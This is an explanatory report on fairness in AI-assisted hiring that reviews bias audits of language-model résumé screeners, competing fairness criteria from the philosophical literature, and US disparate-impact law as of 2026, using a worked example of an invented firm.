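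In one of the best-known early audits, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models in 2024. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can match résumés to jobs. According to Keita and colleagues, the three models favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases. Nghiem and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that models often rank white-associated names above Black-associated ones. Several later audits found the opposite preferences.

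| Audit | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate full teaching applications from 1 to 5 | 8 | Women rated moderately higher than men, and minorities generally higher than white applicants |
| Karvonen and Marks | Decide whether to interview, given company details | 8 | Black and female applicants favoured, by up to 12 points |
| Castleman and colleagues | Choose between equally qualified candidates | 9 | White men generally chosen least; GPT-5 nearly even |
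| Gao and colleagues | Decide whether to interview, given a short profile | 14 | One 2023 model favoured white and male names; later models showed no gap or the reverse |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | 5 | Male versions 0.98% to 2.82% higher |
| Roy and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100, India | 4 | No significant average difference between surnames associated with protected castes and tribes and other surnames |

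Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the gap in favour of white names was 2.12 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, −0.61 for GPT-4o mini (2024) and −0.14 for GPT-5.4 mini (2026). The last gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of models first overcorrected and then improved.

That may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo rated women and minorities *higher*. They gave it whole applications and asked for a rating, while Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and asked for one word. Either the task or the model version could explain the difference in results.

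The task the employer gives the model also matters. In Gao and colleagues' study, a DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points in interview decisions, but in Keita and colleagues' study, a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men. A single model could plausibly do both, since the tasks are different.

A forced choice can also magnify a tiny preference. If a name adds a tenth of a point to a score out of 100, it will rarely move anyone across a cut-off, but it could decide every choice between two otherwise equal candidates. This may help explain the uneven choices Castleman and colleagues found.

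Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that context matters, because they changed the context while keeping the models and résumés the same. The preference for Black and female applicants persisted when they removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the name of their racially diverse school district with that of a mostly white one and found much the same pattern.

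An employer can't infer from these results which groups its own screener favors. To find out, the employer has to test the model and instructions it uses on the kinds of jobs it fills.

### Recruiters working with recommendations

Employers often keep a person in charge of the final choice. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied how this affected gender balance at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them a list of recommendations, which they can use or skip. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

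The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal contact rates.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations | 0.854 |
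| – people they contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| – people they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than either the algorithm or recruiters working without the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts".

The evidence for that is weaker than it appears in the table, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the type of job. The algorithm's top recommendations were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), so the two sets of jobs probably differed from the start. The ratios also compare everyone in the database, not just those qualified for each job, so some of the gap may reflect which occupations had vacancies.

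In the study, recruiters' choices from the list were more balanced than the list itself, but that won't always happen. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. An employer that relies on human review should compare selection rates before and after that review.

### Tools assembled from several vendors

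A screening tool may combine a parser that extracts facts from résumés, a ranker from another company and a cut-off set by the employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that each part can meet its own fairness standard while the whole system discriminates. They draw on published research and regulations, not on measurements of a working system, but simple arithmetic shows how this could happen.

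Suppose the invented firm uses three components:

- The parser ignores names, so it passes a paired test. However, it can't read a résumé template that is more common in group B, and it drops those applications.
- The ranker sends forward half of each group, so it has equal selection rates.
- The firm sets a pass mark on an online test. This satisfies the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which looks for selection rates at least 80% as high as those of the most successful group.

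| | A | B | B's rate at this stage, relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Read by the parser | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Sent forward by the ranker | 450 | 360 | 100% |
| Above the firm's pass mark | 270 | 180 | 83% |

Overall, 27% of group A and 18% of group B get through, so B's rate is 67% of A's, well below the four-fifths threshold. Swapping names would not reveal what the parser did, because both copies of a résumé would use the same template. The firm would have to count how many people from each group entered and left each stage, including those whose applications the parser dropped.

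Even after finding the problem, the firm may be unable to fix it. It can move its own pass mark but can't rewrite the vendor's parser, and the vendor may not know how the firm has configured the rest of the system. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that contracts specify who must correct a problem, how quickly and at whose expense. They also want employers and vendors to record the component versions and settings used for every decision. They advise repeating the audit after each update and at least every three months, since vendors can change their components at any time.

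## Choosing a fairness criterion and defending the choice

The invented firm cannot satisfy every fairness criterion with its 750 interviews, so someone has to choose between them. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, discusses why differences between groups should concern us and how to decide which groups matter. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued over such questions since the COMPAS dispute without agreeing on a criterion, but they have shown that some popular reasons for choosing one are bad.

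### Calibration and the coin-flipping argument

The argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who gets it. If 0.8 meant an 80% chance of success in group A and a 60% chance in group B, a manager who treated equal scores alike would unknowingly hold the groups to different standards.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that calibration within groups is the only one that fairness might require. Hedden imagines people who are each given a coin at random and then assigned at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses this number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could predict better, and this one ignores which room people are in, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

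Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Of those who got heads, share predicted correctly | 90% | 60% |
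| Of those who got tails, share wrongly predicted heads | 30% | 40% |
| Of those predicted heads, share who got heads | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm is calibrated but violates every other criterion on Hedden's list, including equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity. A single fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not always require that criterion. If Hedden is right, the theorems in the previous section do not show that fairness is impossible, because a fair algorithm does not have to satisfy all the conflicting criteria.

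Calibration is clearly not enough for fairness, and Hedden does not claim that it is. The invented firm could ignore résumés and give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.35. These scores are calibrated, but they would give all 750 interviews to A. An employer that never thinks about fairness will also often end up meeting this criterion, because training a model to predict well tends to calibrate it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning*, proved that, under reasonable conditions, a model gets closer to calibration within groups as its loss gets closer to the lowest possible.

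Hedden's critics reply that people are not coins. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they accept that the other criteria are not necessary for every system, but argue that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. They think the criteria might even be necessary for some of these systems.

Hedden admits that the example is unrealistic. People have not been oppressed for being in room B, and the room has no effect on the coin, whereas race and gender affect applicants' education and experience. Applicants also don't come labeled with their true chance of success, so the employer has to estimate it from whatever it chose to record, which may be less informative about one group than another. Unequal error rates could then result partly from the employer's choices, which cannot happen in the coin example. The example refutes the claim that fairness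 *always* requires equal error rates, but someone could still argue that fairness requires them of employers in particular circumstances.

Another problem with calibration is that everyone belongs to many groups. In the earlier example with unrecorded interviews, 80% of applicants with strong résumés would be good at the job in both A and B, but the figure was 95% for those who interviewed very well and 70% for the others. A score of 0.8 is calibrated for A and B, but it is too low for the applicants who interviewed very well and too high for the rest. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. A defender of calibration can answer that only some groups matter morally, but then needs a separate argument about which ones.

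### Error rates as a warning sign

Calibrated scores don't help a good worker who doesn't get an interview. Under the firm's highest-score rule, good workers from A have an 80% chance of an interview, compared with 57% for good workers from B.

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration and predictive parity help people decide what to *believe*, while fairness is usually about what they *do*. What people should do depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. Because rabies is fatal if untreated, a doctor may recommend shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have the disease. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one.

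Hellman thinks fairness requires striking the same balance between false positives and false negatives for each group. A court would discriminate, for example, if it convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Hellman looks for this kind of double standard by comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, and calls equal ratios *error ratio parity*.

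The invented firm fails this test. In group A, it interviews 20% of unsuitable people and passes over 20% of good workers, a ratio of 1. In group B, the figures are 8% and 43%, a ratio of about 0.18. But the firm uses the same cut-off for both groups, so it weighs the mistakes the same way in both. The ratios differ because B has more weak résumés.

The main objection to judging fairness by error rates is that they are averages over a whole group, including people whose cases are easy to decide, so they change with the mix of easy and hard cases. In the coin example, most coins in room A are easy to call, while those in room B are all close to even. The same rule therefore makes more mistakes in room B, and Hellman's ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Finding a double standard would require comparing borderline cases.

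Hellman accepts the objection and treats unequal ratios as a sign that something may be wrong. The employer then has two reasons to investigate: the data may be inaccurate, for instance because managers underrate B, or it may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board's prediction may be correct, but acting on it makes people suffer again for having been victims. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*. The invented firm may be doing the same if B's résumés are weaker because B's applicants went to worse schools.

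This is a sensible use of error rates, though it gives an employer less guidance than a criterion would. The firm now has a reason to find out why it interviews only 57% of B's good workers, but Hellman's argument does not establish what the figure should be.

### Miscalibration in ordinary hiring

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges calibration with an example that involves no algorithm. A hiring committee considers 500 men and 500 women. Past sexism kept women from gaining the experience they needed, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. The committee ignores the candidates' sex and correctly judges 90% of the qualified candidates and 90% of the unqualified ones.

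| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people approved | 162 of 180 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Unqualified people approved | 32 of 320 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| Approved people who are qualified | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

A paired-résumé test would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen expects most people to agree that there is none. Yet the committee's approval is a much better sign of ability in a man than in a woman. To change that, the committee would have to demand more evidence from women. Even if it gave every man a bonus of five points, approved men might still be more likely to be qualified than approved women. Men could then complain of bias under a procedure that favoured them, which seems absurd.

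Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three claims cannot all be true:

1. Miscalibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and criminal sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. Miscalibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

People might reject the second claim because courts belong to the state, because punishment is a harm and a job is a benefit, or because only the courts use an algorithm. Lippert-Rasmussen finds none of these differences convincing and proposes dropping the third claim, at least when the miscalibration reflects only different base rates. He is more tentative about this solution than about the inconsistency it is meant to resolve.

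Lippert-Rasmussen also uses the hiring example to argue that an objection to error rates as a fairness criterion applies to calibration too. The philosopher Robert Long had argued that Black defendants have no complaint about a higher false positive rate as such, because a white defendant with the same record would get the same score. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that an unqualified man in the hiring example has no complaint about miscalibration either, because his 10% chance of being approved by mistake would be the same if he were an unqualified woman.

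Hedden could reply that the committee gives yes-or-no verdicts and that it violates predictive parity, which Hedden also rejects as a requirement of fairness. Calibration would matter if the committee gave probabilities. If it said that everyone it approved had a 69% chance of being qualified, the average for all 260 people, that figure would be too low for the men and far too high for the women.

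To give accurate probabilities, the committee would have to count being a woman as evidence against an applicant. Hedden discusses a similar conflict between calibration and ignoring group membership, and is inclined to keep calibration. In hiring, many people would choose to ignore group membership instead. The invented firm avoids this dilemma only because a strong résumé means the same thing in both groups.

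### Selection rates and past injustice

The moral case for equal selection rates depends on why the groups differ. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi propose that an employer should equalise selection rates if and only if differences in the predictive features come from unjust social disparities or measurement errors.

Fabris and colleagues note that employers treat past experience as a key sign of suitability, although women and ethnic minorities have often worked in different industries and been less likely to reach senior positions. Recruiters also favour prestigious universities and certain extracurricular achievements, which are more common among people from wealthier families. If group B has half as many strong résumés as group A for reasons like these, a firm that selects on résumés carries that disadvantage into its hiring decisions.

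The main objection to equalising selection rates is that firms hire individuals, who deserve to be judged on their own merits. To equalise the rates, the invented firm would replace 125 strong applicants from A with 125 weak ones from B. The rejected applicants from A did not cause B's disadvantage. Hedden also points out that when base rates differ, even an algorithm that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would select the groups at different rates, and presumably it would not be unfair just for that reason.

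Supporters can answer that the injustice partly shapes people's measured merit. But even if they are right, equal selection rates are an imprecise remedy. Suppose unequal schooling explains the whole gap in résumés. Then 250 of B's 750 weak applicants would have had strong résumés if they had gone to better schools, but the firm doesn't know which ones. If it picks 125 of the 750 at random, only about 42 of those picked would have had strong résumés with better schooling.

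Hedden suggests looking for remedies outside the algorithm. A city that charges drivers to reduce traffic can keep charging poor drivers and compensate them through the tax system. Similarly, society could deal with unequal schooling directly and let employers use accurate predictions. Hedden accepts that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that there is sometimes good reason to change even a fair algorithm. A firm that says schools should fix the problem ought to consider how likely they are to do so.

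### Two worldviews

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that people who disagree about fairness often start from different assumptions, which they rarely state. The paper distinguishes the qualities an employer would like to judge, such as knowledge of the job (the *construct space*), from what the employer can record, such as years of experience (the *observed space*). A fair decision treats people similarly if they are similar in the construct space. Since nobody can observe that space directly, any claim that a decision is fair has to rest on an assumption about it.

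They describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews:

- *What you see is what you get*: the records preserve the real similarities and differences between people almost exactly.
- *We're all equal*: the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities. (Favier and colleagues used this name for a different assumption.)

They prove that each worldview supports a different kind of rule. Under the first, an employer can be fair by giving similar scores to people with similar records. This doesn't extend to yes-or-no decisions, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Under the second, an employer avoids discrimination by giving the groups similar outcomes, even if its records are distorted. But if the groups really differ, equal outcomes discriminate against the better-qualified group.

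Both worldviews combine a claim that evidence could test with one that it could not.

| Worldview | Testable claim | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | Résumés and ratings measure the chosen quality equally well in both groups | This is the right quality to judge people by, rather than, say, what they could have achieved with better schooling |
| We're all equal | The groups have similar distributions of a quality that someone has defined and can measure | The employer should treat the groups as equal even if they differ, because the difference is not their fault |

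Friedler and colleagues recognise that "we're all equal" can be read in both ways, but treat the two readings as a single axiom because the mathematics is the same. An employer that has to defend its decision can't treat them as one. If it carefully reassessed its staff and found that the base rates really are 50% and 35%, that would refute the factual claim but not the moral one.

They also cite the economist John Roemer, who thinks people should not suffer for the circumstances of their birth but should be held responsible for their own effort and choices. On this view, disagreements between the worldviews can be about when in a person's life society should make up for unequal circumstances. Someone could think it should do so before university admission but not before a job application. Data that show when gaps between groups appear cannot determine the age at which people become responsible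 for them.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this model and stresses that the construct space is unknowable, in which case not even the factual claims are testable. That seems right for a quality such as potential at birth, one of Friedler and colleagues' own examples. But it is too pessimistic about the ability to do a particular job, which an employer can at least measure in more than one way.

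### Judging rules by their effect on welfare

Kasy thinks most of these criteria measure the wrong thing. They allow an employer to treat people unequally as long as the difference reflects their contribution to profits, so they protect the employer's interests more than those of disadvantaged groups. Kasy proves that as an employer gets closer to maximising profits with perfect information, gaps in error rates and departures from predictive parity shrink towards zero, but inequality between the groups can remain just as large.

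Kasy would instead estimate how each rule affects the distribution of people's welfare. This requires deciding whose welfare counts, how to measure it, and how much extra weight to give people who are worse off. Equal selection rates would not equalise welfare, because giving both groups the same share of jobs still leaves a group worse off if it started that way, and people within each group are also unequal.

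To apply the method to the invented firm, suppose that people from A would otherwise earn $40,000 a year and people from B $20,000, and that the job pays each of them $10,000 more. If we measure welfare by the logarithm of income, one common way to give more weight to the poor, the raise is worth 0.22 to someone from A and 0.41 to someone from B. The table shows the total gain under two assumptions about what happens after the interviews.

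| Rule | Everyone interviewed gets and keeps the job | Only good workers keep the job, and the others gain nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 213 | 170 |
| Equal selection rates | 236 | 158 |
| Equal opportunity | 232 | 160 |

The ranking of the policies reverses between the two assumptions. Under the first, the best policy would give every interview to someone from B, for a total of 304. Under the second, no policy beats the highest-score rule. An employer using Kasy's approach therefore needs to know what happens to both the people it hires and the people it rejects, but few employers follow up with those they reject.

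It also needs a way to limit the result, since few people would accept a policy of interviewing nobody from A. Kasy allows a compromise that gives some weight to the employer's profits, but someone would have to choose the weight.

Hellman raises a different problem in response to Aziz Huq, a legal scholar who would judge criminal-justice algorithms by whether they benefit a minority group as a whole. If an exam gives low grades to many well-prepared men, less skilled men who never took it may benefit because they face less competition for jobs. Hellman argues that this benefit does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The same objection applies to any measure of total welfare in which gains to some people cancel out unfairness to others.

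### How far facts can settle the choice

Facts can defeat a particular reason for choosing a criterion, and they rule the criterion out if it has no other support. Someone who supports equal selection rates because they believe the groups are equally able needs another reason if good evidence shows that the groups differ in ability. Someone who trusts calibrated scores because they believe the scores reflect real ability also needs another reason if managers turn out to underrate group B. Someone who chooses a rule for its effect on welfare may have to switch after learning how many new hires keep their jobs.

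But even complete information would not settle every disagreement. Suppose the invented firm knew exactly who would be good at the job, why the groups' résumés differed, and what would happen to each person afterwards. If it also had 850 interviews to offer instead of 750, it could interview all 500 good workers from A, all 350 from B, and nobody else. That would satisfy calibration, predictive parity and equal error rates, but the selection rates would still be 50% and 35%. Two people who agreed on all these facts but held different values could still disagree about whether the firm should do anything about the difference.

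People can still give reasons for choosing one criterion over another, so the choice isn't just a matter of taste. One criterion may be morally correct, or correct for a certain kind of decision. Hedden describes a case that seems fair and shows that it violates most criteria. Lippert-Rasmussen shows that people may be holding courts and employers to different standards without a good reason. Someone faced with arguments like these may have to change their mind or accept an unwelcome conclusion. An employer that thinks it has found the right criterion needs an argument of this kind, even if its data are accurate.

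### Who gains and loses under each allocation

The hypothetical firm's three ways of allocating its 750 interviews are all consistent with the same facts, but they benefit different people and depend on different moral assumptions.

| Rule (interviews for A, B) | Who gains | Who loses | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores (500, 250) | All 750 applicants with strong résumés | 250 good workers with weak résumés, 150 of them from B | The firm may judge people by their present résumés, however the differences arose |
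| Equal selection rates (375, 375) | 125 weak applicants from B, of whom 25 would be good | 125 strong applicants from A, of whom 100 would be good, and the firm | The difference in résumés is unjust or mismeasured, and it is the firm's job to offset it |
| Equal opportunity (395, 355) | 105 weak applicants from B, of whom 21 would be good | 105 strong applicants from A, of whom 84 would be good, and the firm | Good workers from each group should have the same chance, even if the firm can't tell who they are |

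(The gains and losses in the last two rows are relative to the highest-score rule.)

The last two rules don't help B's 250 strong applicants, who get interviews under every rule. The highest-score rule already ends the past recruiters' unfairness to strong applicants from B. The other two rules address a different problem, which is that B has fewer strong résumés.

Equal opportunity is harder to defend here than its name suggests. It is meant to give good workers an equal chance, but under it 21 more good workers from B get interviews and 84 fewer from A do. A supporter has to explain why equality between the groups justifies such a large drop in the total. Equal selection rates reduce the total slightly more, but someone who believes the gap in résumés is unjust at least has a direct reason to choose them.

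The firm also has to defend the highest-score rule, even though using one cut-off for everyone may look neutral. It has to explain why it should judge people by résumés that reflect unequal opportunities.

### What HR staff and job seekers understand and prefer

An employer might prefer to leave the choice of criterion to the people it affects, who would need to understand the options. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. The researchers built a dashboard that used artificial data to show how a job-matching algorithm treated different groups, then asked 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers to find the worst-off group, set the importance of four fairness measures and investigate the cause of a bias.

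Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. But naming the group did not require much understanding of the measures or the dashboard. The median score on questions about them was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards, and participants with higher scores were no more likely to name the right group. Participants who spent longer on the task did better.

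People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with how well they answered the questions (0.26). HR employees did no better than job seekers. These measures are easy to confuse, even in the paper itself, which defines the "impact ratio" so that low values suggest discrimination but later says that a high ratio means the algorithm is unfair.

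These results come from a single online session in which people used the dashboard for about 17 minutes, so they may underestimate what people could learn with more time. They also reveal little about the choice facing the invented firm, because none of the four measures concerned calibration or error rates. Two compared selection rates, and the other two checked whether similar people got the same result and whether changing someone's group would change their result.

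Some studies have examined which fairness measures people prefer. Verheyden and colleagues included equal selection rates partly because a 2021 study had found that this measure matched people's intuitions. They also cite studies in which people's preferences varied even after researchers had explained the measures. Much of this work concerned loans or child welfare, and people may think differently about jobs.

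Even a large, well-informed majority would not show that a criterion was fair. The result depends on who votes. If the invented firm asked everyone it had hired, 74% of the voters would come from A, because the firm used to favour A. People may also vote for whatever benefits them, and a majority can be content with a rule that treats a minority badly.

Consultation is still useful. Job seekers may know about obstacles that no personnel file records, and HR staff may know which managers' ratings to doubt. People may also have a right to be heard on decisions that affect them, whatever they say. But the employer should treat their preferences as evidence to weigh, and look at the reasons behind them.

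### What a written justification should contain

Official guidance often leaves this decision to the employer. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that policy documents on AI offer little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness, and so avoid setting priorities among values. An employer that says it follows such a document has not explained its choice. Besides checking that its rule is lawful, it should write down:

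1. Which decision the criterion applies to, which applicants it covers, and what the employer means by a good worker.
2. Which criterion it chose, how large a gap it will tolerate, and which other criteria it fails and by how much. Under the highest-score rule, the invented firm would have to state that it interviews 80% of A's good workers but only 57% of B's.
3. Which facts it relies on, the evidence for them, and what would change its mind. If it assumes that managers rate both groups accurately, it should say how it checked.
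4. Which moral premise it relies on, in words that people can disagree with. "We judge applicants by their present qualifications, even where these reflect unequal schooling" is a moral premise. "Our model is unbiased" is not.
5. What it would say to those who lose most. Under equal selection rates, this includes the strong applicants from A who would have had an interview under the highest-score rule.
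6. Which alternatives it considered, including changes outside the model. The invented firm could recruit more widely in group B, or offer a short work test that lets good workers with weak résumés show what they can do. A more accurate test would also reduce the number of people it misjudges in both groups.
7. Who made the decision, whom they consulted, how they checked that those people understood the options, and when they will review it.

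## What the law settles and what it leaves to the employer

An employer has to check that its rule is lawful before defending it on moral grounds. Suppose the invented firm is in the United States and A and B are racial groups. The main federal law is then Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability.

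### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their group. The firm's past recruiters hired 80% of strong applicants from A and 40% of equally strong ones from B, which is good evidence of disparate treatment. A model that scores two identical résumés differently because of race does the same thing, even if its designers meant well.

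Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court adopted this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants than white ones, and neither had much to do with performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

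A paired-résumé test checks for something close to disparate treatment, while a comparison of selection rates checks for disparate impact. The screener that ignored names but put forward 50% of group A and 25% of group B would pass the paired-résumé test, though its selection rates would raise questions about disparate impact.

### The order of proof

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that reads the law narrowly, sets out the three steps of a case:

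1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The first step can be hard when a tool has several parts. In the earlier example of a parser, a ranker and a pass mark from different sources, group B's selection rate was at least 80% of group A's at each stage but 67% overall. Title VII lets an applicant challenge the whole process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. An employer that counts who enters and leaves each stage can separate them, so its records may show the applicant which part to challenge.

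At the second step, the invented firm would point out that 80% of people with strong résumés do well and only 20% of those with weak ones. This defence depends on the quality of the ratings used to judge who does well. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a company's study partly because it compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, and nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used.

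The third step would not force the firm to adopt equal selection rates, because that rule finds 525 good workers instead of 600 and so is not equally effective. But an applicant could argue that the firm should use a short work test if the test found as many good workers at a similar cost and narrowed the gap.

### What the four-fifths rule measures

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule of thumb, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The firm's highest-score rule selects 25% of B and 50% of A, a ratio of 0.5. Its past recruiters hired 17.5% of B and 50% of A, a ratio of 0.35.

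Failing the test does not prove a violation, because the employer can still justify the practice at the second step. The Guidelines also allow for chance. If a firm interviews two of four applicants from one group and one of four from another, the ratio is again 0.5, but with so few applicants it is almost no evidence of a real difference. Chance is very unlikely to explain the invented firm's gap of 25 percentage points, which is more than 11 times the standard error. A gap too small to fail the test can still count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant.

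The ratio is calculated without regard to who is qualified. Even if the firm interviewed every good worker and nobody else, as in the earlier example, the ratio would be only 0.7. The rule also compares selection rates but not rejection rates. If a firm accepts 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82 and the firm passes, even though it rejects the second group ten times as often.

To reach 0.8 with 750 interviews, the firm would have to interview about 416 people from A and 334 from B. It would find about 50 fewer good workers than under the highest-score rule. It would also need a lawful way to move those interviews from one group to the other, which is harder.

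### Changing scores and discarding results

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which government employment offices reported applicants' test results as ranks within their own racial group.

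This ban seems to rule out the standard way of meeting several fairness criteria, which is to use a separate cut-off for each group, as the rules for equal selection rates and equal opportunity did in the earlier examples. An employer might argue that a model's score for a résumé is not a "test", but even if a court agreed, choosing a weak applicant from B over a strong one from A because of race would still be disparate treatment.

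An employer also may not be free to throw out a result because it dislikes the racial pattern. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven gave firefighters written and oral promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

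The Court accepted that the pass rates failed the four-fifths rule, but it held that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact case before taking race-based action to avoid one. New Haven could show a gap in pass rates, but not that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

### How far an employer may redesign a model

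*Ricci* concerned people who had already taken an exam. The Court added that Title VII does not prohibit an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. On the more permissive reading, a firm may compare several models during development and choose one that predicts well with a smaller gap, because no applicant has yet earned anything under the rejected models and the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. Supporters can also cite the third step of the order of proof, under which employers are expected to consider alternatives with less impact.

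The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter reading, under which a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its aim is to alter the racial balance. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), takes a similar view of demographic data. She told NPR that if such data motivate a decision even in part, "you're into unlawful territory" (*Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

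The stricter reading is hard to reconcile with the third step. An employer can lose a case for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact, but if it adopts that alternative in order to reduce the impact, it seems to have the forbidden purpose. The Office treats a refusal as a sign that the employer's stated reason is a pretext, which explains why refusing can be unlawful but not how an employer could safely adopt the alternative.

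The table applies both readings to the remedies from earlier sections. These are predictions from general rules, not from court decisions about training weights.

| Remedy | Does an applicant's own group affect their result? | Permissive reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights that use group to estimate past hiring probabilities | No | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if the aim is accuracy |
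| Parity weights, with a model that cannot use group | No | Arguably lawful | Probably unlawful, since the aim is balance |
| Parity weights, with a model that uses group | Yes | Hard to defend | Unlawful |
| A separate cut-off for each group | Yes | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |
| A work test for everyone, added to narrow the gap | No | Lawful | Doubtful |

Importance weights are the easiest to defend, because they use group only to correct for past recruiters' choices and leave every score in the example unchanged. They can also support the employer's defence. The Guidelines ask an employer that validates a test to report statistical adjustments for "restriction of score range", which arises when only those hired have performance ratings. An employer that uses weights for this purpose should record why each one depends on group.

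Parity weights are easier to challenge legally. If the model uses group membership as an input, applicants from different groups with the same résumé get different scores, which is different treatment. If it doesn't, they get the same score, so an objection would have to rest on the designers' purpose in choosing the weights.

Employers once had another defence under *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, the Justice Department has said that later rulings have "fatally undercut" those decisions. In the opinion itself, the department puts this slightly more carefully, as something "some might argue", and concludes that at a minimum employers may use race only to remedy specific past discrimination. The Supreme Court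 has not overruled either case.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department quotes the order's objection that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. The EEOC then stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints.

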